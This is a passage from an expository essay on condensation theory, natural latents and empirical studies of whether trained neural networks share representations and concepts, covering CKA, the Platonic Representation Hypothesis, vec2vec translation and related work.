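| Token 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 22 |

The factored code never uses more bits than necessary to answer a query. Across the seven queries, the raw code uses 5 extra bits in total, the scrambled code 9 and the fourth code 3. The scrambled code is as short as the factored one but has the worst score, because even a question about one token requires reading the whole codeword.

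### The simple score and the conditioned score

The *simple score* of a query A adds up the entropies of all the latents that the clerk has to fetch:

simple score(A) = Σ H(Y_S), over every scope S that overlaps A.

This charges too much when one notebook makes another shorter. Suppose we keep the topic latent but let each token's own latent name the word in full, as "cat", "dog", "hammer" or "saw". A query about one token then costs 1 + 2 = 3 bits. But the clerk always has the topic notebook to hand when reading the token's notebook, so one bit is enough to say which of the topic's two words it is. The *conditioned score* allows for this:

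conditioned score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose scopes contain S and more), over the same scopes.

The query now requires only 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the minimum. Eisenstat calls a set of latents a *perfect condensation* if its conditioned score equals the entropy of the answer for every query. If the simple score also equals that entropy for every query, the condensation is *simply perfect*. The factored code is simply perfect, while the version with full words is perfect but not simply perfect.

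When the conditioned score is above the minimum, the excess has two possible sources. Let F be all the latents that the clerk fetches for query A. They determine the answer, X_A, so H(F) = H(X_A) + H(F|X_A), and therefore

overpayment = [conditioned score(A) − H(F)] + H(F|X_A).

The part in brackets is information that the clerk reads more than once, such as the topic in the raw code. The other part is information in the pile that the answer doesn't reveal, such as the two extra bits that someone who asks about one token gets from the scrambled code. Neither part can be negative.

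In a perfect condensation, every latent must be recoverable from any single given variable in its scope, so that it holds no irrelevant information. To avoid repetition, two groups of latents may share information only through the latents with larger scopes that they have in common.

Some worlds have no perfect condensation. Suppose two of the given variables are fair coin tosses, and a third records whether they differ. Any two of these variables are independent, so no two of them share any information. Each variable therefore needs its own one-bit latent, and a query about all three takes 3 bits although the answer has only 2 bits of entropy. If long random strings replace the tosses, the excess grows in proportion to their length, so even an approximately perfect condensation may be impossible.

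### Why perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same given variables. Any latent of Alice's forms a bundle with all her latents whose scopes contain its scope. This bundle and Bob's bundle for the same scope are functions of each other.

The proof can reuse the argument about natural latents. Suppose Alice's bundle is for tokens 1 and 2, so it includes everything she stores that contributes to both. Her condensation is perfect, so either token alone determines the bundle. Bob's latents for token 1 and his latents for token 2 share information only through the latents that contribute to both, so his bundle for the same tokens mediates between them. Any latent that mediates between two observables determines every latent recoverable from each of them, so Bob's bundle determines Alice's. Swapping Alice and Bob proves the other direction. Repeating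 this step, adding one token at a time, extends the proof to larger scopes.

The theorem has to compare bundles because individual latents may not match. For example, Alice might record each word choice as 0 for cat or hammer and 1 for dog or saw, while Bob might use 0 for cat or saw and 1 for dog or hammer. Both codes have perfect scores, but Alice's bit for a token gives no information about Bob's unless we also know the topic, in which case either bit determines the other.

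Scope also distinguishes the two psychologists' latents, as long as some tests isolate an ability. For example, there might be three large batteries of tests: a verbal battery that depends only on verbal ability, a numerical battery that depends only on numerical ability, and a mixed battery that depends on both in various proportions. Each ability, suitably rounded, takes 5 bits. The first psychologist's verbal latent contributes to the verbal and mixed batteries, and the numerical latent to the numerical and mixed ones. The second psychologist's "general ability" and "tilt" both affect all three batteries, so they merge into one 10-bit latent. Someone who asks only about the verbal battery then has to read 5 unnecessary bits, and the same is true for the numerical battery, so the total waste is 10 bits.

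The second model predicts just as well, but the first is better organised. A mixture of three parts verbal and five parts numerical ability would fail for the same reason. But if every battery depended on both abilities, the two abilities would form a single latent under either description, and condensation would not favour one over the other.

Demski says in footnotes that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to look for common ground between agents without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski also points out that the mathematics gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to renaming.

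### Natural latents as a special case

Any exact natural latent, Λ, provides a perfect condensation. We let Λ contribute to every given variable and store each variable in full as a latent of its own. A query A then has a conditioned score of

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ), over every variable i in A.

Mediation makes the variables independent given Λ, so the sum equals H(X_A|Λ) and the total is H(Λ, X_A). Redundancy means X_A determines Λ, so the total is H(X_A), the minimum. If mediation or redundancy holds only approximately, the total exceeds this minimum by at most the sum of the two errors.

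No scope is larger than Λ's, so Λ is a bundle by itself. The agreement theorem therefore implies that two natural latents over the same variables determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also proved this directly.

We can also go from a condensation back to natural latents. We choose some of the given variables and collect every latent that contributes to at least two of them. In a perfect condensation, this collection mediates between the chosen variables, and we can still recover it after dropping any one of them. The stricter kind of natural latent must be recoverable from each variable alone. The collection meets this requirement if whatever any two of the chosen variables share is shared by all of them.

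The three batteries show what condensation adds. The verbal and numerical batteries are independent, so only a constant is recoverable from both, and a constant doesn't explain why either correlates with the mixed battery. The batteries therefore have no natural latent as a set, but they have a nearly perfect condensation with two shared latents.

### Approximate agreement

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, which is Theorem 6.8 in his paper, covers condensations that are not perfect. A simplified version comes from adding up the errors in the argument above. Suppose we can almost recover Alice's latent, Y, from each of k groups of given variables, B₁ to B_k. Let Z be all of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one variable in every group, and let δ be the largest amount by which his latents violate the independence condition. Then

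H(Y|Z) ≤ H(Y|B₁) + … + H(Y|B_k) + (k − 1)δ.

Larger groups make Alice's latent easier to recover, which lowers the error. But more of Bob's latents then contribute to every group, so it may take many of his to determine one of hers. The theorem is most informative when moderately small groups are enough to recover her latent.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an *almost perfect condensation* to get simpler conclusions. It has a limited number of latents, which nearly satisfy the independence condition, and each latent is nearly recoverable from any group of observations that contains enough of those in its scope. In Eisenstat's example, the latents are the biases of loaded dice drawn from a bag, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but if a die contributes to enough sums, a large set of them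 reveals its bias.

A condensation is *well separated* if the scopes of its different latents differ by more than a minimum number of observations. If two almost perfect condensations are both well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one still depends only on a small set of latents in the other.

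Eisenstat says that he can prove theorems like these, but he does not give the proofs. He also says that the definition has varied and has no good reference yet. He calls the dice example rather artificial and wants more realistic ones. When he wrote, the definition had no clear connection to the scores. The formula for overpayment partly connects them, because low overpayment on every query implies that the latents are recoverable and nearly satisfy the independence condition. The reverse implication requires a stronger assumption about which groups of observations reveal a latent.

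Whether there are enough observations sometimes depends on more than their number. Suppose a latent describes the shape of a region, and each observation is the colour of one point. A hundred points close together reveal less about the shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule about coverage, such as requiring every point of the region to lie within a certain distance of an observed point. The theorem would still apply, but someone has to choose the rule, and Eisenstat would prefer the choice itself to be approximately unique.

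### Trees, branches and random walks

Medium-sized structure is harder to handle. Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's approximate position and orientation and smaller latents for details such as its branches. To recover the tree latent without a branch latent, we must be able to infer the tree from observations that avoid that branch. This is easy if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but if it makes up a large part of the tree, leaving it out gives a poor idea of the tree's shape. The tree and the branch are then too close in scale for the strongest agreement result to apply, even though people have ordinary words for both.

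Some systems have structure at every scale. Near its critical temperature, the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, forms large regions of aligned spins that contain smaller ones. Physicists simplify such systems by replacing groups of spins with coarser variables, which they can choose in several ways. Eisenstat wants to know what the objectivity theorem implies about two such choices, but does not yet have an answer.

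His clearest example is a random walk, in which a walker moves one step left or right at random each time. One way to organise the walk is to cut it at some intermediate time, store the position there as the top latent, then do the same for each part, and so on down to single steps. Given the position at a cut, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it. The independence condition therefore holds exactly for any choice of cuts, and nothing about the walk makes one choice better than another.

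Suppose Alice cuts a 1,000-step walk at step 500 and Bob cuts it at step 450. Alice's top latent has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Knowing only Bob's top latent leaves about 3.9 bits of uncertainty about hers. But if Bob's lower layers include the positions at steps 498 and 502, knowing both reduces the uncertainty to just under 1 bit. So a few of Bob's latents together nearly determine one of Alice's, even if no single one does. Eisenstat asks whether such few-to-one matches are the best possible result.

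This would be a milder failure for DragonGod's proposal than no match at all, because Bob's model still contains an approximate embedding of Alice's concept, and the embedding has only a few inputs. But "the position at step 500" is no more natural than "the position at step 450", and most efficient models of the walk need not have a separate latent for either.

### Scoring features from trained networks

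Eisenstat's theory defines a good condensation but provides no algorithm for finding one. In an early attempt to apply the score to neural networks, a researcher began with a four-layer transformer trained on the three-token world. A linear probe recovered the topic perfectly from the transformer's activations. The scope of that feature was less obvious, because a direction in activation space doesn't specify which tokens it is about.

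Two reasonable methods gave different scopes because they measure different things. The first uses mutual information to find which tokens a concept carries information about. The topic has mutual information with all three tokens, so this method assigns it to all three and produces the factored code. The second finds which predictions the network uses the concept for, by deleting the feature and checking which predictions get worse. The network reads from left to right and can't determine the topic until it has read the first token, so only the predictions of tokens 2 and 3 get worse. This method produces the code that uses 3 bits more than necessary.

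For larger tests, the researcher took 50,000 short stretches of text and recorded a network's activations at the last token of each. The researcher then extracted features in three ways: with a sparse autoencoder, with principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and with random directions as a control. Each feature became a yes-or-no concept that was "on" above a threshold. The researcher assigned scopes by mutual information, kept the most informative features, and compared the score at each method's best threshold with the score for storing every token separately.

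The first test used invented sequences of eight tokens, so the correct concepts were known. There were seven hidden yes-or-no concepts: one about all the tokens, one about each half, and one about each neighbouring pair. Each concept was true 15% of the time. The autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and their best threshold turned each feature on 15% of the time, matching the true rate. The other two methods did much worse.

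The autoencoder also had the best score on the openings of 50,000 children's stories, followed by principal components and then random directions. The order was the same for a small transformer and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, though the gaps were smaller than in the invented data. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight words. The top principal component mostly indicated whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "to".

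On a third task, principal components performed best by a wide margin. Each prompt listed five random words and then repeated the first. GPT-2 small had to continue with the second word, which it did 75% of the time. The concept shared by the first and last positions was the identity of the repeated word. Specifying it from 50 possible words took log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

The test allowed only four features. The autoencoder's top features each responded to a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four such features, each on for 2% of the prompts, carry about 0.56 bits in total. The principal components each responded to about a fifth of the words, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. When the researcher reduced the pool to eight words, the principal components' lead shrank, as this explanation predicts.

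So the score depends on whether a method's assumptions suit the concept. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that are usually off, which works well for rare yes-or-no concepts but splits a concept with 50 possible values into separate features. These features all have the same scope, so under the theory they would be one latent.

Two control tests gave the expected null results. Random stretches of web text have little structure tied to particular positions, and GPT-2 can't do the two-digit addition that the other control required. In both tests, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the tokens separately. Several choices in the procedure were arbitrary, and turning features into yes-or-no concepts discards much of their information. The number of possible scopes doubles with each extra token, so the full score takes too much computation for long texts.

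These experiments test the score as a way to compare methods but, as the researcher acknowledged, not the agreement theorem. Testing the theorem would require checking whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts at the same scopes, for example by training two autoencoders from different random starting points. Earlier work found that such autoencoders learn different features, but the theorem is about bundles, which might match even when single features don't. If the bundles also differed, the theorem could still be true, because the representations might not score well enough for it to apply.

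### Notebooks made of actual text

Demski's notebooks contain text, but the theorems concern entropies, which are averages over many possible worlds. Eisenstat is also developing an algorithmic version, which replaces random variables with particular strings and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. This version would suit DragonGod's proposal better, since our universe is a single case rather than a random draw. Another researcher has sketched proofs of agreement for two small arrangements of latents but has not completed a general proof that the latents match one to one.

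*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple version. A top program can read a list of other strings and must print every observation. To score a query, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still prints the right answer, then add up the lengths of what is left. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, a good arrangement would have a top program, a string for "red square", a string for each particular square and one for the background. A query about one pixel of a square needs the top program, the "red square" string and the string for that square, which is a lot to read for one pixel. A query about the whole square needs the same three strings, and its score is nearly optimal.

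This version handles small pieces of information poorly. Suppose the observations are 1,000 random bits, about 70% of them ones. An optimal code needs about 881 bits. But a separate string for each observation has to be at least one bit long, so these strings take 1,000 bits, and a latent that records the 70% saves nothing. Encoding the observations in pairs, with the shortest codeword for two ones, reduces the total to about 905 bits. Answering a question about one observation then requires reading the codeword for a pair, which averages 1.81 bits. The score therefore rewards lumping unrelated observations together, although a theory of concepts should separate them.

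Demski proposes a fix in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). Ordinary codes count every symbol as the same length, but a symbol could instead count as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its assigned probability. If sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally likely, each day's weather can then have its own symbol of 1.58 bits, so several days needn't be mixed into one codeword. Demski is unsure how best to work this out in full. According to *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Eisenstat has a similar, possibly unfinished approach in which the top latent generates a probability distribution over the other latents, and each of them counts as log₂(1/p) bits.

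### What the score leaves out

The score counts only what the clerk fetches and ignores how much is stored. Demski notes that this makes the theory depend on guests asking several questions at once. In the small world, answering a question about one token takes 2 bits under either the factored or the raw code, so the topic latent helps only with queries about two or more tokens. Demski finds the assumption of joint questions hard to justify except by the results it makes possible, since any list of questions can count as one longer question.

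One alternative is to count the bits stored as well as the bits fetched. Suppose guests ask about one token at a time. The factored code stores 4 bits and fetches 2, the raw code stores 6 and fetches 2, and the scrambled code stores 4 and fetches 4. The total is 6 for the factored code and 8 for each of the others. The factored code would tie with the scrambled one if we counted only storage, and with the raw one if we counted only fetching. Demski suspects that such a trade-off might lead to a similar theory of abstraction, but nobody has proved an agreement theorem for it.

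Condensation also puts no penalty on the clerk's computing, which matters more for DragonGod's proposal. It does penalise Bob's two-bit cipher for the topic, in which one of the bits is a coin toss. Both bits must contribute to all three tokens, even though the toss is irrelevant to them, so each of the seven queries requires one bit too many.

Encrypting a latent with a fixed cipher adds no random bits, so it doesn't change the score. The algorithmic version would count the length of the decryption program in every query that uses the latent, but not the program's running time. Under condensation, as with natural latents, an embedding can therefore exist without being simple.

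Condensation helps more with pointing because each scope has at most one latent. Alice can therefore single out a latent by listing the given variables it contributes to. In the small world, three yes-or-no answers specify any scope, and "whatever all three tokens have in common" picks out the topic without labelled examples. In a larger world, the pointer might be "whatever these 40 photographs of a wood have in common", which could include the season and the camera as well as the trees. Adding photographs from other seasons and cameras would narrow it down. Bob can follow the pointer only if he has the same given variables as Alice and knows which of his correspond to which of hers.

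## How far trained networks share embeddings

The theorems on natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two models must contain the same concepts. Trained networks may not meet these conditions, so researchers have compared networks directly, mostly by measuring how similar their whole representations are. DragonGod's proposal is about single concepts, such as whether "tree" has a simple embedding in each network. Two networks can be very similar overall without both having such an embedding, or very different overall and still both have one.

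### What the similarity measures ignore

One family of measures compares *kernels*. A kernel is a table that gives the similarity of every pair of inputs according to a network, usually the sum of the products of their activations. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, shifts two such tables, K and L, so that their rows and columns average zero, and then computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

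CKA is 1 for identical tables. Suppose two networks each represent a picture with 101 independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If "tree" is the only feature they share, CKA is 1/101, or about 0.01, given enough pictures, even though we can read "tree" from a single number in both networks. Now suppose they share 100 other features and only the first network also has "tree". CKA rises to 100/√(100 × 101), or about 0.995, although the second network contains no information about trees.

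CKA also ignores rotations. If two networks have identical kernels, some rotation or reflection turns one network's activations into the other's, so linear probes can read the same concepts from both. But a concept that occupies one neuron in the first network might be spread over a thousand in the second.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. It doesn't measure how far away those neighbours are. It can also miss a concept that a network stores in a direction with little variation, because such a direction barely affects which inputs are close together.

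A third method, *model stitching*, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer and tests whether the combined network still works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The combined network performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Success shows that the later layers receive what they need for their own task, but the first network could still lack a concept that they don't use.

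### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. In their account, pictures and sentences are different projections of the same world, and larger models trained on more varied tasks get closer to representing that world.

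"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar nearest neighbours for each image, while the weaker ones varied more. The paper also used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to test whether vision models place two pictures close together when language models place their captions close together. The agreement was greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

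The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten per item. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for 1,024 unrelated pairs, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions. This last reason is the closest to DragonGod's efficiency condition, though a tendency towards simple solutions doesn't guarantee an efficient representation.

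Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealised world. They consider learners that must distinguish observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, the product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

This is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so a vision model and a language model should end up with the same kernel.

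The small world of animals and tools shows how a concept can emerge from this. Suppose each word now has a 10% chance of coming from the wrong topic. If one word in an outcome is "cat", any other word is "cat" 41% of the time, compared with 25% overall. Their pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.41/0.25), or 0.71 bits, and it is the same for "cat" and "dog". For "cat" and "hammer" it is log₂(0.09/0.25), or −1.47 bits. If we add 0.38 to every value, we can reproduce the whole table from one number per word, which represents its topic and is about +1.05 for the animals and −1.05 for the tools. A learner that saw pictures in the same arrangements would find the same numbers, possibly with the signs reversed.

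Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption omits most of a picture, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from a reviewer of Huh and colleagues' paper. They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, as we would expect if missing detail limits that agreement.

Some critics accept that representations are becoming more alike but reject the conclusion that they are converging to a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a model is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, which have more opportunities to appear as the space of possible correlations expands, and calls for a stronger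 criterion for what a representation is about. DragonGod's proposal assumes less here than the Platonic hypothesis, since a concept can have simple embeddings in many models whether or not those models mirror an ultimate reality.

### Correcting the scores for chance and scale

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

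One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. With a limited number of test inputs, unrelated features correlate slightly by accident, and wide networks have more features to correlate. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent features with a variance of 1, the squared accidental correlations sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, where d₁ and d₂ are the widths and n is the number of inputs. If both networks have width d, this makes their CKA roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.2 if each had 256 such features and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Real features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width.

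Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption. They repeat the entire search for the best layers on many shuffled sets and find the score, c, that only 5% of the results exceed. They then convert the original score, T, to

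(T − c)/(1 − c),

and replace negative results with zero. A raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25 if shuffled data often reached 0.80.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation can be rotated to match another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

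*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore constructs a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it builds a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that the two networks' trees share.

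After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than shuffled data did, and the overlap generally increased with model size. It also had a correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap, but this is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because the two measures partly count the same links. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, since otherwise swapping it in would make the tree shorter. At least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join nearest neighbours.

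You and colleagues then put the lengths of links in both networks on a common scale and reduced the credit for each shared link whose length differed. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differed by 10% counted for about 0.39 of a match. The local measure kept 39.2% of its original value and the global one 34.9%. At a setting ten times as strict, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some decline is inevitable under a stricter rule, but the relationship between agreement and model size also weakened. The same pattern appeared in comparisons of video and text models.

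Shared neighbours are useful for DragonGod's proposal because if pictures of trees are neighbours in two networks, a rule that labels a new picture by its closest labelled examples can work in both. But such a rule needs stored examples, so it may be much longer than a linear probe. Similar neighbours alone do not guarantee that a concept has a short reading rule.

### Translating between text models

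A translator between two networks would give more direct evidence, because anyone who could read a concept in one network could then read it in the other. In the terms used for simple embeddings, if a program T converts representation r₂ into r₁ exactly, then

K(c|r₂) ≤ K(c|r₁) + K(T) + a small constant.

T may be long, but the same T works for every concept. If T is linear, it turns every linear probe for r₁ into an equally small linear probe for r₂.

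In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained translators between models that convert a text into a vector, usually of 768 numbers. Their method, vec2vec, has to learn how two models' vector spaces correspond without receiving both models' vectors for the same text. It is trained on a million vectors from each model, computed from separate sets of passages.

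Each model has its own input and output network, and a shared network connects them through a common space. Training combines several requirements:

- A second set of networks, trained to detect translations, should be unable to distinguish them from real vectors, either in the common space or in the target model's space.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
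- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return almost unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between pairs of texts.

To test a translator, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 new texts and checked how often the closest real vector in the target model belonged to the same text. A random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. These are some of the results, with the accuracy of using the original vector without any translation for comparison:

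| Translation | Wikipedia answers and queries, untranslated | Wikipedia answers and queries | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| E5 to GTE | 100% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 80% | 1% |

The tests on tweets had only 800 candidates. Stella, E5 and GTE all descend from the language model BERT, and their vectors match without translation. On medical records, untranslated vectors from E5 to GTE were right 98% of the time, and translating them lowered accuracy. The impressive results are between models with different ancestors, whose untranslated vectors never matched.

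Translations can fail even when their average similarity to the correct vectors is high. Jha and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between each translated vector and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. When translating from Granite to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87. A comparison method with access to all the candidate vectors scored 0.85 but almost never identified the right text. Vectors in the target space can evidently be so similar that even a wrong answer gets a high cosine.

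Translation was less reliable for CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. Vec2vec matched 35% of texts from Granite to CLIP and 72% from CLIP to Granite. But it matched almost none between CLIP and GTE in either direction, and about 1% between CLIP and E5. Descent from BERT doesn't explain these failures, because Stella also descends from BERT, and vec2vec matched 31% and 61% of texts in the two directions between Stella and CLIP.

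Training was also unstable, so a failed run doesn't show that no translation exists. In a test with 15 random starting points and a fixed training time, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy for related models, but only 3 did for unrelated models. With 10,000 vectors from GTE instead of a million, translation into GTR was right 1% of the time, compared with 81% for 50,000 vectors. Removing any main component of the method reduced accuracy to zero.

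If swapping two concepts left an embedding space looking the same, it would be impossible to tell from unpaired vectors which concept was which. Accurate translation suggests that these spaces have few such symmetries, at least for ordinary text. In those cases, someone who had pointed to a concept in one model could use the translation to point to it in another, without more labelled examples.

The vec2vec translators are non-linear networks, so they could be producing much of the alignment themselves. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for this kind of alignment. A linear map between two spaces of 768 numbers still has 589,824 weights, but a probe transferred through it needs only 768 weights and a constant.

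### Matching single concepts

Jha and colleagues also tested whether translation preserved particular attributes. They took the translated vector of a tweet and found the closest of 19 topic labels in the target model. Between models with different ancestors, that label was correct 24–37% of the time, about as often as when they compared untranslated tweets and labels within one model.

Translation preserved specific concepts less well than the broad topics of tweets. In a test on medical records, success meant that at least one of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, applied to the patient. The success rate was 76–100% within a single model but only 9–36% after translation between models with different ancestors. Some information about rare diseases evidently survived, even for diseases that never appeared in the translators' training data, but translation can lose most of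 the finer distinctions that a doctor would need.

Networks can learn similar relations between colours from very different data. Huh and colleagues arranged colours in space according to how often they occur near each other in images. They also arranged colours using language models trained only on text. Both arrangements roughly resembled human colour perception, with similar colours close together. This is better evidence of a shared set of relations than of a shared reading rule, because the arrangements don't show how many bits it takes to read "blue" from each model.

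Other researchers have looked for matching neurons. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Such examples show that some matches exist, but not how common they are. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 language models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the models.

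That rate understates how much the models share. Suppose one network stores two independent features, a and b, in separate neurons, and another stores (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each neuron in the first network correlates with each neuron in the second at about 0.71 in absolute value, so no pair matches well. But a weighted sum of the second network's two neurons recovers either feature exactly. Under DragonGod's proposal, both networks contain simple embeddings of a and b, although the second network's rules are slightly longer.

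Matching the features of sparse autoencoders avoids relying on individual neurons, but the autoencoders add variation. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and the two shared only about 30% of their features. A low match rate between the features of two different networks could therefore be due as much to differences between the autoencoders as to differences between the networks.

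### Accurate predictions without the expected concept

Three studies from 2025 challenge the inference that networks that perform well share internal structure. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their trajectories accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. The formulas they found made no physical sense and varied with the sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation.

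It is easy to see how a model could predict an orbit without using force. Suppose a planet moves around a circle centred on its sun, and turns by an angle θ between observations. Its positions, measured from the sun, satisfy

xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos θ xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

A predictor can estimate 2 cos θ from past positions and continue a circular orbit perfectly, without a variable for force or mass. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but a predictor can follow it without those variables too. A model can therefore learn many regularities about trajectories without storing the one quantity that explains them all.

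Because Vafa and colleagues' test involves further training, it is closer to a measure of pointing cost than of simplicity. Training on a few labelled forces did not lead the model to the intended rule. A short program might still compute force from the stored positions, with the masses supplied where necessary, but the model had no strong tendency to find one.

The model predicted well, but it was probably inefficient in DragonGod's sense, using far more data and storage than necessary. A short program with Newton's law and a method for updating positions works for every solar system, whereas a transformer has a great many learned weights. The study is therefore a weak counterexample to the proposal, but a stronger objection to treating high accuracy as proof that a network has found an efficient representation.

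Kumar and colleagues compared networks that each had the simple task of producing a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary process, and others from ordinary training by gradient descent. The researchers displayed what each neuron computed as an image, which let them see how the network built up its output. Networks that produced the same output had very different internal representations. The evolved networks tended to represent a regularity once and reuse it, while the trained ones often split it into disconnected pieces and mixed it with unrelated regularities.

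A network can draw a symmetrical face by computing one half and mirroring it, or by computing each half separately, which takes nearly twice as much storage. The face is the same either way, but only the network that mirrors has a convenient variable for "width of the eyes". The other network represents the width of each eye as a separate quantity, and the two happen to be equal.

By this standard, the disordered networks were inefficient in storage, although they may have run as quickly as the evolved ones. They were also not world models, since each only reproduced one picture and predicted nothing. The result casts doubt on the assumption that training reliably produces efficient representations, because nearly all large networks are trained by gradient descent, as these were. It doesn't contradict the claim that efficient representations contain simple embeddings. Kumar and colleagues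 suggest that large models may have the same disorder, but their small networks can't establish this.

Nielsen and colleagues studied the problem mathematically, for a family of models that includes standard language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations must be closely related. Write h and h′ for their last hidden states, and D and D′ for the matrices whose rows are the differences between the vectors for pairs of tokens. The log-odds between tokens are Dh in one model and D′h′ in the other, so

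Dh = D′h′.

If the rows of D′ span the space of h′, we can solve for h′ as a linear function of h. Every concept with a linear embedding in the second model's last hidden state then also has one in the first model's.

The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have very dissimilar representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is small. For example, one model might give "oak" a probability of one in a million and "birch" one in a billion, while another swaps those probabilities, and both give all the rest to "cat". The divergence is only about 0.00001 bits because both words are so rare. But the log-odds of "oak" over "birch" change from +6.9 to −6.9, which requires a large change in the hidden state, the token vectors or both.

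Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that performed well but had dissimilar representations. They then defined a stricter distance between models' predictions. Models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

Their theorem concerns accurate models and doesn't require or measure efficiency in data, storage or time, so some of the dissimilar models might be efficient and others not. The theorem doesn't rule out DragonGod's proposal, but any proof of the proposal would have to use the efficiency condition, because nearly optimal prediction alone isn't enough.

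### Shared data and shared methods

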